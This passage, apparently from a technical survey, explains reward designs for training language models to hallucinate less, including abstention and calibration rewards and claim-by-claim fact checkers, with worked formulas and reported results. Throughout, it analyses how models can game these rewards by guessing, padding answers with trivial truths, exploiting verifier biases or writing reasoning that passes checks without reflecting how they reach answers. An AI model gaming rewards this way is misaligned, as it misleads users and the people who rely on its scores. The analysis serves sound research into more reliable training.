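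More elaborate versions did not help. In one, the researchers first sampled 256 answers to each training question and gave a reward of 1 for "I don't know" if none was right. Truthfulness on CRAG fell from 37.2 to 32.7, perhaps because the list of questions the model couldn't answer went out of date as it learned. Training on fixed preference pairs with DPO left the hallucination rate at 43.7%. Refreshing the pairs after each round lowered it to 29.5% by the third round, but it rose again in the fourth.

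Larger models also benefited, though they had less to gain. For Llama-3.3-70B with retrieval, the average hallucination rate across the four benchmarks fell from 28.6% to 21.0%. On CRAG, two other judge models gave almost the same results as the main judge for the 8-billion-parameter model, so the improvement does not seem to depend on one judge's mistakes.

### Checking the reasoning as well

Models that reason at length before answering can reach a right answer through false statements, and a reward for the final answer then reinforces both. Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, added a check of the reasoning. Their reward is the sum of three parts:

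- Format: +1 if the output has the required structure and −1 otherwise.
- Answer: +2 if it is right, +1 if the model declines and −1 if it is wrong.
- Facts: the share of claims in the reasoning that a knowledge base supports, from 0 to 1, or 0 if the reasoning contains no claims.

GPT-4o-mini grades the answer, splits the reasoning into claims and checks each one against retrieved passages. Under the answer reward alone, answering earns a higher expected reward than declining when the probability of being correct, p, is above two thirds. The reward for supported claims can change this threshold. If F is the share of claims supported in the reasoning behind an attempt and G is the share behind a refusal, the model earns more by answering when p > (2 + G − F)/3. A refusal with no checkable claims has G = 0, so if 60% of the claims behind an attempt are supported, the threshold drops to 47%.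 This gives the model an incentive to state some true facts and then guess.

The researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter reasoning models. The next table shows the results for one of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on 300 questions from SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, and 300 from its Chinese counterpart.

| Reward | SimpleQA: wrong | SimpleQA: declined | Chinese: wrong | Chinese: declined |
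|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 78.0% | 20.3% | 68.3% | 25.7% |
| Format only | 74.0% | 24.0% | 74.3% | 20.0% |
| Format and facts | 80.7% | 17.3% | 75.3% | 17.3% |
| Format and answer | 60.7% | 37.3% | 41.0% | 55.0% |
| Full reward | 57.7% | 40.7% | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Full reward, but −1 for declining | 78.7% | 20.3% | 84.3% | 8.7% |

The full reward cut wrong answers on SimpleQA by 20 points, entirely because the model declined more often. It got about 1.7% of the questions right both before and after training. With accuracy this low and a threshold anywhere near two thirds, the model should have declined almost every question, but it still attempted 59% of them and got 97% of those wrong.

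The reward for declining seems to account for most of the improvement. The model made more errors when trained with the facts reward but not the answer reward than when trained with the format reward alone. On the Chinese questions, it did much worse with the full reward than without the facts reward. Giving −1 for declining lowers the answer reward's threshold to zero. With that change, the model at first declined more often, then learned to guess, and its errors rose again.

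Checking the reasoning may have other benefits. The model trained on format and facts scored 47.5% on GPQA-Diamond, the set of hard science questions, compared with 39.4% for format alone. The model trained with the full reward scored only 36.9%, below the 40.9% from before training. When Ren and colleagues sampled five answers per question and averaged the results, the full reward raised the GPQA score slightly, from 45.5% to 47.0%. In the same test, it cut wrong answers on SimpleQA from 62.5% to 48.3%, compared with 50.7% for their own run of TruthRL. That 2.4-point advantage over TruthRL is small given the extra work of checking every claim in the reasoning.

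### Rewarding honest confidence

A confidence threshold fixed during training may not suit every user. A student revising for a quiz might want an answer with a 40% chance of being right, but a pharmacist would not. Developers could instead have the model state its confidence and let each application decide which answers to show.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. With z = 1 for a right answer and z = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

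R = z − (q − z)².

The squared term is the Brier penalty, which weather forecasters have used since 1950. At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 and a wrong answer earns −0.81.

A short calculation shows that honesty is the best strategy. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected Brier penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q².

Subtracting this from the expected value of z, which is p, gives the expected reward:

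E[R] = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The last term is zero when q = p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model gets the highest average reward, p², by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is 70%, stating 70% gives an average reward of 0.49, while stating 100% gives 0.40. Because p² grows with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

The reward needs both the correctness term and the Brier penalty. With the Brier penalty alone, a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence gets a perfect score. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods, which rewarded only calibration, have this flaw. The flaw returns if the logarithmic penalty common in machine learning replaces the Brier penalty, even if the correctness term stays. An honest answer with probability p of being correct then scores p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is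 negative whenever p is below about 65%. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0, so it would do better. The Brier penalty avoids this because it can never exceed 1.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA after removing some of the paragraphs needed to answer the questions, which left many questions without a clear answer. They measured calibration error by sorting answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size.

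| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right/wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right/wrong reward plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The right/wrong reward's calibration error of 0.37 equals the share of wrong answers, as it would for a model that always claimed certainty. RLCR almost removed this error on HotpotQA, while accuracy fell by about one point. In a separate run on mathematics, it cut the error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar tests, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was still large, at 21 points, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right.

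Good calibration doesn't guarantee that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 62% of the time and always states 62% confidence is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help users choose which answers to trust. On HotpotQA, confidence scores under RLCR were useful but far from reliable, with a right answer scoring higher than a wrong one in about 69% of random pairs, compared with 50% under the right/wrong reward.

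Most of the improvement came from the reward. When the model trained with the right/wrong reward was prompted to analyse its uncertainty, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without this analysis, and skipping it cut the average answer from 249 tokens to 113.

Wei and colleagues object that even a perfectly calibrated model gives wrong answers if it always answers. An application can hide answers below a chosen confidence, but users who see the raw output may overlook a low confidence score. RLCR also gives the model no incentive to abstain, since p² is never below zero, the reward for a wrong answer with zero confidence.

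A 2026 successor trains confidence separately from the answers. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, sample several answers to each training question and measure how much their meanings vary, on the theory that a model's answers scatter when it doesn't know. They convert this spread into a probability of error, using a set of questions with known answers. The model then learns to state an uncertainty u close to that target v, with the reward

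R = 1 − max(0.05, |u − v|).

Any u within 0.05 of the target gets full marks. Training leaves the answers themselves unchanged.

On questions like those used in training, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.07, compared with 0.16 for a reward based on the Brier penalty. On GSM8K, which the model had not trained on, it fell from 0.32 to 0.03, compared with 0.33 for the Brier version. The two methods were about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones. The Brier version lacked RLCR's correctness term, but this probably made no difference, because adding the same number to every reward for a fixed answer doesn't change GRPO's advantages. The experiment therefore compares two ways of teaching confidence and doesn't test whether training answers and confidence together, as RLCR does, would work better. It also covers only one 7-billion-parameter model.

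### How often current models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on many topics. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, so it measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Google's models guess far less often. Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), an October news report, gives rates of 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon.

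Models that know more don't necessarily guess less. Astra has the second-highest accuracy on the same test, behind only Claude Fable 5.2, and Carbon guesses more often than the weaker Argon. We can't tell from these rates which rewards the companies used, but leading models can behave very differently when they don't know an answer.

Artificial Analysis divides wrong answers by the number of questions a model didn't answer correctly, while the training studies divide by all questions, so their hallucination rates aren't directly comparable. Suppose one model gets 90 of 100 questions right, gets six wrong and declines four, while another gets 20 right, gets eight wrong and declines 72. By Artificial Analysis's measure, the first has a hallucination rate of 60% and the second 10%, although the first makes fewer errors. On the same measure, the rate for the Llama model in Wei and colleagues'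 CRAG test would fall from 85% to 45%, instead of from 43.5% to 19.4%.

A benchmark's scoring also sets a threshold for abstaining. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% in its overall index and avoiding hallucination a weight of 5%. If these scores simply add up, a model that gets half the questions right, answers a quarter wrongly and declines the rest would raise its expected score by guessing on another question only if its chance of being right exceeded about 67%. If a benchmark counted only right answers, any chance of being right would make guessing worthwhile.

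## Checking long answers claim by claim

A request such as "Tell me about Marie Curie" has no single correct answer to compare a reply with. The reply may also contain dozens of statements, some true and some false, so a single verdict on the whole text loses most of the information. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that biographies written by ChatGPT contained about 35 pieces of information each, and that 40% of their sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. It therefore splits a text into short claims and checks each one against evidence, an approach many later methods follow.

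### From a biography to a score

Suppose a model writes this biography:

"Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911. She is an inspiration to us all. She died in Paris in 1934."

The only factual error is the place of death, which was a sanatorium in the French Alps. In FActScore, a language model first breaks each sentence into "atomic facts", which contain one piece of information each. A program then retrieves passages from Wikipedia for each fact, and a language model reads them and decides whether they support it. The result might look like this:

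| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| She was born in Warsaw | Supported |
| She was born in 1867 | Supported |
| She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 | Supported |
| She won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911 | Supported |
| She is an inspiration to us all | Not supported |
| She died in Paris | Not supported |
| She died in 1934 | Supported |

FActScore is the factual precision, here 5/7 or 0.71. It leaves out replies that decline to answer.

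The opinion in the third sentence lowers the score even though nobody could check it. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) therefore extracts only verifiable claims, each describing a single event or state with the details needed to identify it. It might extract four from this biography: the birth in Warsaw in 1867, each of the two prizes, and the death in Paris in 1934. A claim counts as supported only if every part of it is, so the correct year of death no longer earns separate credit. The precision is now 3/4, or 0.75.

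SAFE, another method from 2024, comes between the two. According to Song and colleagues, it reuses FActScore's extraction prompt and adds two steps. A model first rewrites vague references, so that "She died in Paris" becomes "Marie Curie died in Paris", and then removes claims that don't seem worth checking. FActScore can leave "she" because it checks every claim against the Wikipedia article on the person in the prompt, but SAFE searches the web, so its claims have to include the name.

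| Step | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims extracted | All | All, then rewritten and filtered | Verifiable ones only |
| Context for extraction | One sentence | One sentence | The sentence and its neighbours |
| Evidence | Wikipedia | Google Search | Google Search, up to ten results per claim |
| Score | Precision | F1 at K | F1 at K |

Song and colleagues asked three people to compare the claims that SAFE and VeriScore extracted from 120 texts. The raters preferred SAFE's list in only 26 of 360 judgments. To save money, the researchers ran SAFE without its filter for this test, but the filter might not have helped much. On five other texts it removed 11% of the claims, and more than half of those were relevant.

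*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of FActScore, keeps FActScore's assumption that every claim matters equally. A wrong place of death therefore lowers a biography's score as much as a wrong Nobel Prize would. In a medical answer, a wrong dose would lower the score no more than a wrong date for the drug's approval.

### Counting what an answer leaves out

Precision gives full marks to an answer with one true claim. SAFE and VeriScore counter this with a measure of recall. Since nobody has a list of what the answer should contain, they set a budget of K supported claims and give full recall to any answer that reaches it. If an answer contains N claims, of which S are supported, then

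precision P = S / N,

recall at K: R = min(S / K, 1),

F1 at K = 2PR / (P + R),

and F1 is zero if no claim is supported. Here are four answers scored at K = 20:

| Answer | Precision | Recall at 20 | F1 at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 claims, 10 supported | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 claims, both supported | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 10 claims, all supported | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 40 claims, 20 supported | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

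The very short answer no longer scores highest, but an answer that is half wrong now scores much higher than it does. The last two answers get the same score, although one contains no unsupported claims and the other contains 20.

As a reward, F1 at K can encourage guessing. While S is below K, the formula simplifies to 2S / (N + K). As with the concept scores described earlier, an extra claim then raises the expected score if its chance of being supported is more than half the current F1. That threshold is 25% for the first answer in the table and 9% for the second. Once an answer has K supported claims, another claim raises the expected score only if its chance of being supported exceeds the answer's precision. Setting K too high for the questions therefore encourages false claims as well as longer answers.

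K is usually set from the answers models write. Song and colleagues used the median number of claims per answer in each field, which was 26 for biographies and 11 for ordinary chatbot conversations. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims. Neither median measures how much detail a particular question needs. Our Curie biography would get an F1 of only 0.20 at K = 26, even if the user had asked for four sentences. Length also had a large effect on the VeriScore of two versions of GPT-3.5. The older one wrote about 16 sentences per answer and scored 56.0 on average, while the newer one wrote about nine and scored 43.5.

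Small changes to the formula can matter too. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) defines recall as min(N / K, 1), which counts unsupported claims as well. At K = 20, adding ten false claims to an answer with ten supported claims and no others would leave its F1 at 0.67. With the VeriScore formula, its F1 would fall to 0.50.

Even the better formula doesn't measure whether an answer contains the right facts. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that has high precision but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. The biography would still get full recall if it had K supported claims about her childhood. To detect the omission, a checker would need a list of what the biography should contain, but Chen, Kulikov and colleagues note that it is difficult to find every relevant fact for an open question.

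### When the source supplies the list

Summaries are easier to check, because the source contains everything a summary should draw on. Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, relied on this to train a model that writes clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. Before training, they used GPT-4o to extract a list of claims from each conversation and stored the lists, so they had to do this only once.

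During training, Llama-3.1-8B wrote three notes for each conversation, and GPT-4o extracted the claims from each note. Recall was the share of the conversation's claims that the note supported, and precision was the share of the note's claims that the conversation supported. For example, omitting a penicillin allergy that the patient mentioned lowers recall, while inventing an allergy lowers precision.

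The reward was F1 multiplied by ten. The researchers used a form of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so large differences between notes count for more than small ones. They trained on 800 conversations and tested on 200 others and on ACI-Bench, a separate dataset.

| Test set | Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as training | Before training | 0.844 | 0.646 | 0.732 |
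| | After training | 0.899 | 0.692 | 0.782 |
| ACI-Bench | Before training | 0.886 | 0.652 | 0.753 |
| | After training | 0.908 | 0.697 | 0.788 |

Both precision and recall improved, so the model didn't simply write less or more. But the reward and these scores came from the same kind of claim check. Separately, GPT-5 compared the notes from before and after training on ACI-Bench. It picked the trained model's notes more often for completeness and brevity, and it counted fewer omissions and invented statements in them. The paper's abstract also reports a preference for their factuality, but its results section describes the two models as almost equal on this. The evidence is therefore stronger that the notes became more complete than that they became more accurate.

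In another version, any note with an F1 below 0.6 got a reward of zero. Training with this cut-off reached an F1 of 0.780 after two passes through the data instead of three. The cut-off exaggerates small differences, since a note with an F1 of 0.59 gets a reward of 0 and one with 0.61 gets 6.1. It could also stall training for a weaker model, because a group provides no training signal if all three notes fall below 0.6. That was probably rare here, as the average F1 was already 0.73 before training.

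A list drawn from a conversation covers what people said, which differs slightly from what a note should contain. It may include details that a doctor would leave out, and if a patient misremembers a dose, a note that repeats the mistake gets full credit. Still, a designer could use the same approach for any text that must be faithful to a source, such as a summary of a contract. For an open question, an expert would have to write the list, which is much like writing a rubric.

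### Where the checks go wrong

The extraction step can produce unverifiable claims. Song and colleagues found that SAFE extracted "All My Sons has key themes" and "3.2 is a number". It also split one sentence about Longwood House into four overlapping claims, including that the house is a place and that it is a museum. If these count as separate supported claims, a policy could raise its precision and recall by writing sentences that split into many trivial truths.

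Other claims lose their meaning when a model splits them. Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as a martial artist. A search may confirm both the victory and the reputation without showing that the victory strengthened the reputation. Explanations contain many such claims, so they are harder to check than biographies.

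The second source of error is missing evidence. Three annotators read the search results for 320 claims and reached these verdicts:

| Verdict | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 176 | 55% |
| Contradicted | 9 | 3% |
| Inconclusive | 135 | 42% |

VeriScore combines the last two groups as "unsupported", but the evidence contradicted only nine of those 144 claims. The researchers then tried to settle 15 of the claims with inconclusive evidence. Reading the full web pages confirmed one, further searching found weak evidence against another, and two were too vague to check. They couldn't settle the other 11. Unsupported claims are therefore not necessarily false, so studies that report their share as a hallucination rate may overstate how much a model invents.

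In training, a true claim marked unsupported has the same effect as a false one. Suppose two answers each contain ten true claims, one about well-known facts and the other about obscure ones, and the search finds support for all ten of the first but only six of the second. Their measured precision is 1.0 and 0.6, and in a GRPO group of two they get advantages of +1 and −1. The policy would learn to prefer facts that are easy to find. This may be acceptable in a general assistant, but it would be a serious fault in a specialist assistant whose users need details that search results rarely show. A designer can look for this problem by running the checker on a few dozen expert-written answers and reading every claim it rejects.

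Finally, the model that judges a claim can misread good evidence or rely on its own memory. In Min and colleagues' study, human annotators judged that 42.5% of the facts in InstructGPT's biographies were supported. ChatGPT's estimate of this share was 82.1% when it judged the facts without any passages, and 47.6% when it had passages from Wikipedia. Most of its remaining errors were unsupported facts that it accepted, and a model can learn to exploit such errors during training.

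Min and colleagues report that their best automatic checkers came within two percentage points of the human score. That score is an average over many biographies, in which errors in opposite directions cancel, so a checker can come close to it and still be a poor reward. Judging every fact by coin toss would give InstructGPT a score of about 50%, only 7.5 points from the human result, but the verdicts would be useless for training. A designer should therefore test a checker on individual claims, or on whether it ranks two answers to the same prompt correctly.

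### The cost of checking every claim

Human checking cost Min and colleagues about $4 per biography, far too much for training. Automatic checking is cheaper but slow. Rajendhran and colleagues calculate that VeriScore needs the following for an average answer of 14 sentences and 23 claims:

- 14 model calls to extract claims, one per sentence
- 23 web searches, one per claim
- 23 model calls to judge the claims

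These 60 requests take about 100 seconds in total. The original version used OpenAI's models and was also expensive. Song and colleagues paid $1,038 to evaluate 400 answers, about $2.60 each, before they trained open models to do the same work.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues needed a faster version of VeriScore to use as a reward during training. The original runs most of its steps one after another, although few depend on each other. The new version sends all the sentences to the extraction model together, runs the searches in parallel, and then sends all the claims to the judging model together. Several copies of Llama-3.3-70B share the work. The average time per answer fell from about two minutes to under five seconds.

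Suppose each training step uses 64 prompts with eight answers each. Checking these 512 answers one at a time would take 17 hours at two minutes per answer, or 43 minutes at five seconds. Running several checks at once would reduce the time further, but each step would still need nearly 12,000 web searches. Storing the results would avoid repeating some searches.

Making fewer requests reduces accuracy somewhat. Rajendhran and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to extract and judge all the claims in one pass, using search results for each sentence. It was 6.6 times as fast as VeriScore, and its scores correlated at 0.80 with VeriScore's. But it missed 15% of the claims that VeriScore found and gave another 18% a different verdict.

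### Rewarding single sentences

A claim check shows which part of an answer is wrong, but ordinary GRPO gives every token the same advantage. An above-average score for the Curie biography would therefore make even "Paris" more likely. Several methods instead use the verdicts to give different parts of an answer different advantages. Most experiments so far have applied these methods to the reasoning a model writes before a short answer. The general objection to scoring this reasoning is that the model may learn to write text that passes the check but no longer reflects how it reaches its answers.

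*The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) introduces Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO). A verifier compares each sentence of the model's reasoning with Wikipedia passages supplied with the question. A sentence scores 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it, and 0 if they do neither, as with "Wait, let me think." The total reward is the average sentence score plus the score for the final answer, which is 1 if correct and 0 if not.

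FSPO then computes the usual GRPO advantage for the whole output and changes its sign for some sentences. Here is the effect in two outputs with advantages of +1.2 and −1.2:

| Sentence | In the better output | In the worse output |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| Neither | +1.2 | −1.2 |
| Contradicted | −1.2 | −1.2 |

The rule makes false sentences less likely and true ones more likely, whether or not the final answer is right. However, it does not account for relevance. A true sentence unrelated to the question gets the full positive advantage, so the method could encourage filler.

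Li and Ng trained on 2,000 factual questions and about 8,000 mathematics problems. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 38.2% to 58.4%. On HaluEval-QA, where a model must choose the correct answer from two, accuracy rose from 48.0%, roughly chance, to 83.0%. Some of this improvement would have come from any reinforcement learning. However, FSPO also did better on HaluEval-QA than GRPO with the same total reward but no sign changes, which suggests that locating the errors helped. Using 4,000 or 8,000 factual questions instead of 2,000 gave worse results on HaluEval-QA.

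### Counting words that appear together

Sentence-level checks make the cost problem worse if a neural network has to read every sentence. Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Math and Code*, replace the verifier with a word count. Their method, CorVer, uses a small model with 0.5 billion parameters to find the subject and object of each sentence, then looks up how often their words occur near each other in Wikipedia. The sentence reward depends on the count:

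| Times found together | Reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 |
| 1 to 4 | −0.1 |
| 5 to 19 | 0 |
| 20 or more | +0.1 |

Each token gets the reward for its sentence plus a reward shared across the whole output, which is mainly +2 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else. The sentence rewards are too small to outweigh the penalty for a wrong answer.

The researchers tested the idea by checking 700 model-written sentences by hand. Only 24% of sentences with a count of zero were correct, compared with 81% of those with a count of 20 or more. In one example, a model gave the wrong ZIP code for Ronkonkoma, New York. GPT-4o-mini accepted it, but CorVer penalised the sentence because the name and the code never appeared together in Wikipedia.

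The count doesn't show how the subject and object are related. The false statement "Marie Curie died in Paris" would almost certainly earn the top reward, because Wikipedia mentions Curie and Paris together many times. Also searching for the words that express the relation lowered the trained model's accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, from 66.2% to 61.3%. CorVer also penalises true statements about obscure subjects, since about a quarter of the sentences with a count of zero were correct. Increasing the penalty for a zero count also lowered accuracy.

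Despite these faults, CorVer did better than FSPO in the researchers' own tests. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of factual questions:

| Model | Before training | FSPO | CorVer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, 3 billion parameters | 30.3% | 33.4% | 37.7% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 40.7% | 44.4% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 28.6% | 29.3% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 32.4% | 34.6% | 37.7% |

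Training the two Qwen models took an average of 1 hour 49 minutes with CorVer, about 10 hours with FSPO, and between 14 and 19 hours with three other methods. CorVer was therefore 5.5 to 10.4 times as fast as the other four methods.

Further runs with the smallest Llama model help to explain the gain. Without word counts, average accuracy was 32.6%. Adding the counts as one average score for the whole output raised it to 35.5%, and assigning them to separate sentences raised it to 37.7%. Both the counts and their assignment to individual sentences therefore seem to matter, although the researchers trained each version only once.

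These results don't show that CorVer makes models more truthful when they are unsure. Both its reward and the tests treat "I don't know" like a wrong answer, which encourages guessing. In a separate check of the Llama model's reasoning, factual precision rose only from 83.7% to 85.0%. The average output in that check contained fewer than two checkable facts, so the experiments provide little evidence about text as dense with facts as a biography.

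### Following each claim to its words

Scoring each sentence as a whole is still coarse, because a sentence can contain both a true claim and a false one. If "She died in Paris in 1934" has the right year but the wrong place, training should make only "Paris" less likely. *FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o to extract individual claims from a model's reasoning and mark the words that each came from. Its program can match about 98% of the claims to the original text.

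A verifier gives each claim a score r from −1 for no support to 1 for full support. The researchers then estimate how far to trust that score. They remove the sentence of evidence that is most similar to the claim, run the verifier again and measure the change in the score, Δ. If the score barely changes, the verifier may have relied on something other than the evidence. The claim's weight is

w = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Δ − 0.16) / 0.2)),

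and the advantage for its words is

(1 − w) · A + w · r · |A|,

where A is the advantage of the whole output. A small weight leaves A nearly unchanged, and a large one lets the verdict on the claim take over.

Suppose a poor output with A = −1 contains a well-supported claim with r = 0.9. If removing the key sentence lowers the claim's score to −0.8, then Δ is 1.7, w is almost 1, and the claim's words get an advantage of +0.90. If the score doesn't change, w is 0.31 and the words' advantage is −0.41.

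This test may work less well for invented claims. If the evidence never mentions a claim, the verifier should give it a low score with or without the most similar sentence. The claim's weight then stays at about 0.31. If r = −0.9 in a good output (A = 1), the claim's words still get +0.41, so training would make the invented claim more likely, though less strongly than before.

Xie and colleagues trained two 3-billion-parameter models on a similar mix of factual questions and mathematics problems to Li and Ng's. They compared FARCA with FSPO, with ordinary GRPO on the same data and with FaithRL, another method that scores reasoning step by step. These are average scores on four tests of factual accuracy:

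| Training | Qwen2.5 | Llama-3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| GRPO | 23.2 | 18.0 |
| FSPO | 20.0 | 16.2 |
| FaithRL | 23.6 | 18.4 |
| FARCA | 25.4 | 20.6 |

FARCA did best, but beat GRPO by only two to three points. For Qwen2.5, spreading each verdict over the whole sentence lowered the average by 1.0 point, and trusting every verdict equally lowered it by 0.9. FARCA also beat GRPO by ten points on a mathematics test, although its training on mathematics problems used ordinary GRPO. More precise treatment of factual claims doesn't obviously explain that gap, so some other difference between the runs may have contributed to the results.

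Results for FSPO conflict. It did worse than ordinary GRPO on both of Xie and colleagues' models, but it was the strongest competitor to CorVer in Fan and colleagues' tests. On Llama-3.2-3B, the only model both teams used, FSPO was 1.8 points behind GRPO in the first study and 0.9 points ahead in the second. The two teams used different tests and training settings, and each found its own method best. Comparisons between versions of CorVer or FARCA that differ in only one part are more informative, and in these, applying verdicts to the right words improved scores by one to two points. A designer who already collects claim-level verdicts could reasonably try this, but it is probably worth fixing the checker's errors first.

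## Checking a whole answer at once, and other cheaper checks

Checking an average answer with VeriScore takes about 60 requests, most of them for single claims. A designer can avoid nearly all of these by asking one question about the whole answer: does anything in it contradict the evidence? Chen and colleagues turned this question into the binary retrieval-augmented reward:

r(x, y) = 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise.

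The researchers did the searching before training. They selected prompts that called for checkable facts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. For each prompt they stored up to ten web pages from a Google search, and they dropped prompts with fewer than three reliable pages. During training, a keyword search picks eight passages from the stored pages, and a 32-billion-parameter model reads them alongside the prompt and the answer. The model is instructed not to count omissions as errors and to allow information the passages don't mention. A wrong date, name, place or cause brings the score to 0.

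Each training step covered 16 prompts with eight answers each, so it took 128 calls to the verifier and no web searches. VeriScore would need about 7,700 requests to check 128 average answers.

### Results against VeriScore and a judge

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with three rewards: the binary one, VeriScore, and an LLM judge's rating of general quality. In the table, the long-answer column gives the share of claims FActScore did not find supported, and the short-answer column gives the share of all questions answered wrongly.

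| Reward | Long answers | Short answers | AlpacaEval | Average of ten general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| LLM judge | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Binary | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

On long answers, the binary reward beat VeriScore by only three points, although the gap was nine points for the smaller Qwen3-4B. The difference was bigger on AlpacaEval, where training with VeriScore lowered the score by 12.5 points and training with the binary reward lowered it by less than one. The researchers stopped VeriScore training after 1,000 steps because further training lowered the general scores, while the other runs typically lasted 2,000. Some of the binary reward's lead in accuracy may come from this longer training, which was possible because the binary reward did less harm to the general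 scores.

The model became more accurate mainly by writing less. Its average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims only dropped from 8.8 to 8.6. Unsupported claims therefore fell from about 21 to 5.

On short questions, the model learned to abstain. It declined to answer 55.2% of PopQA, a set of questions about famous and obscure subjects. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% of all questions, while right answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. When the model had to answer every question, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, so training had not erased its knowledge.

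### Why padding doesn't pay

Suppose a biography of Marie Curie contains three correct facts and a wrong place of death. The table compares the share of supported claims with the binary reward as the text changes.

| Answer | Share supported | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|
| Three correct facts and the wrong place | 0.75 | 0 |
| The same, plus four truisms such as "She was a scientist" | 0.88 | 0 |
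| The three correct facts | 1 | 1 |
| The three correct facts plus four truisms | 1 | 1 |
| One truism | 1 | 1 |

Adding truisms to an answer raises its VeriScore even if an error remains. Under the binary reward, only removing or correcting the error helps. Chen and colleagues found that the model trained with VeriScore wrote vaguer, more general text, while the one trained with the binary reward kept its details.

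The last three rows also show that the binary reward is the same for every error-free answer, however it is written. This is useful because, in the ideal end point described earlier, training multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/β). Every error-free answer gets the same factor, so a detailed one stays as likely relative to a brief one as it was before training. Chen and colleagues prove a result of this kind, that the reward lowers the probability of answers with errors and preserves the distribution of the rest. With a graded score, though, the factor at β = 0.05 is 7.4 times as large for an answer scoring 1 as for one scoring 0.9, even if the better score comes from padding.

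The yes/no score is only part of the explanation. General quality still fell when the researchers turned VeriScore into a yes/no reward with a cut-off at 0.5. It also fell when they rewarded the share of claims that the evidence did not contradict, because the model wrote correct but less relevant statements. When the same verifier gave ratings from 0 to 10, the model exploited the verifier's bias toward certain styles. Only a single yes/no verdict on the entire answer avoided these problems.

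### Short answers, silent documents and "I don't know"

A reward that requires every claim to be right favours short answers. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, an answer with 10 claims has a 60% chance of containing no errors, and one with 20 claims has only a 36% chance. An answer with one error gets the same 0 as an answer with ten, so a policy whose answers all contain errors gets no reward for making fewer errors unless it eliminates them all.

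In practice the verifier is more lenient than this, because it penalises only contradictions. At the 3% contradiction rate that annotators found for VeriScore's claims, an answer with 20 claims would pass 54% of the time.

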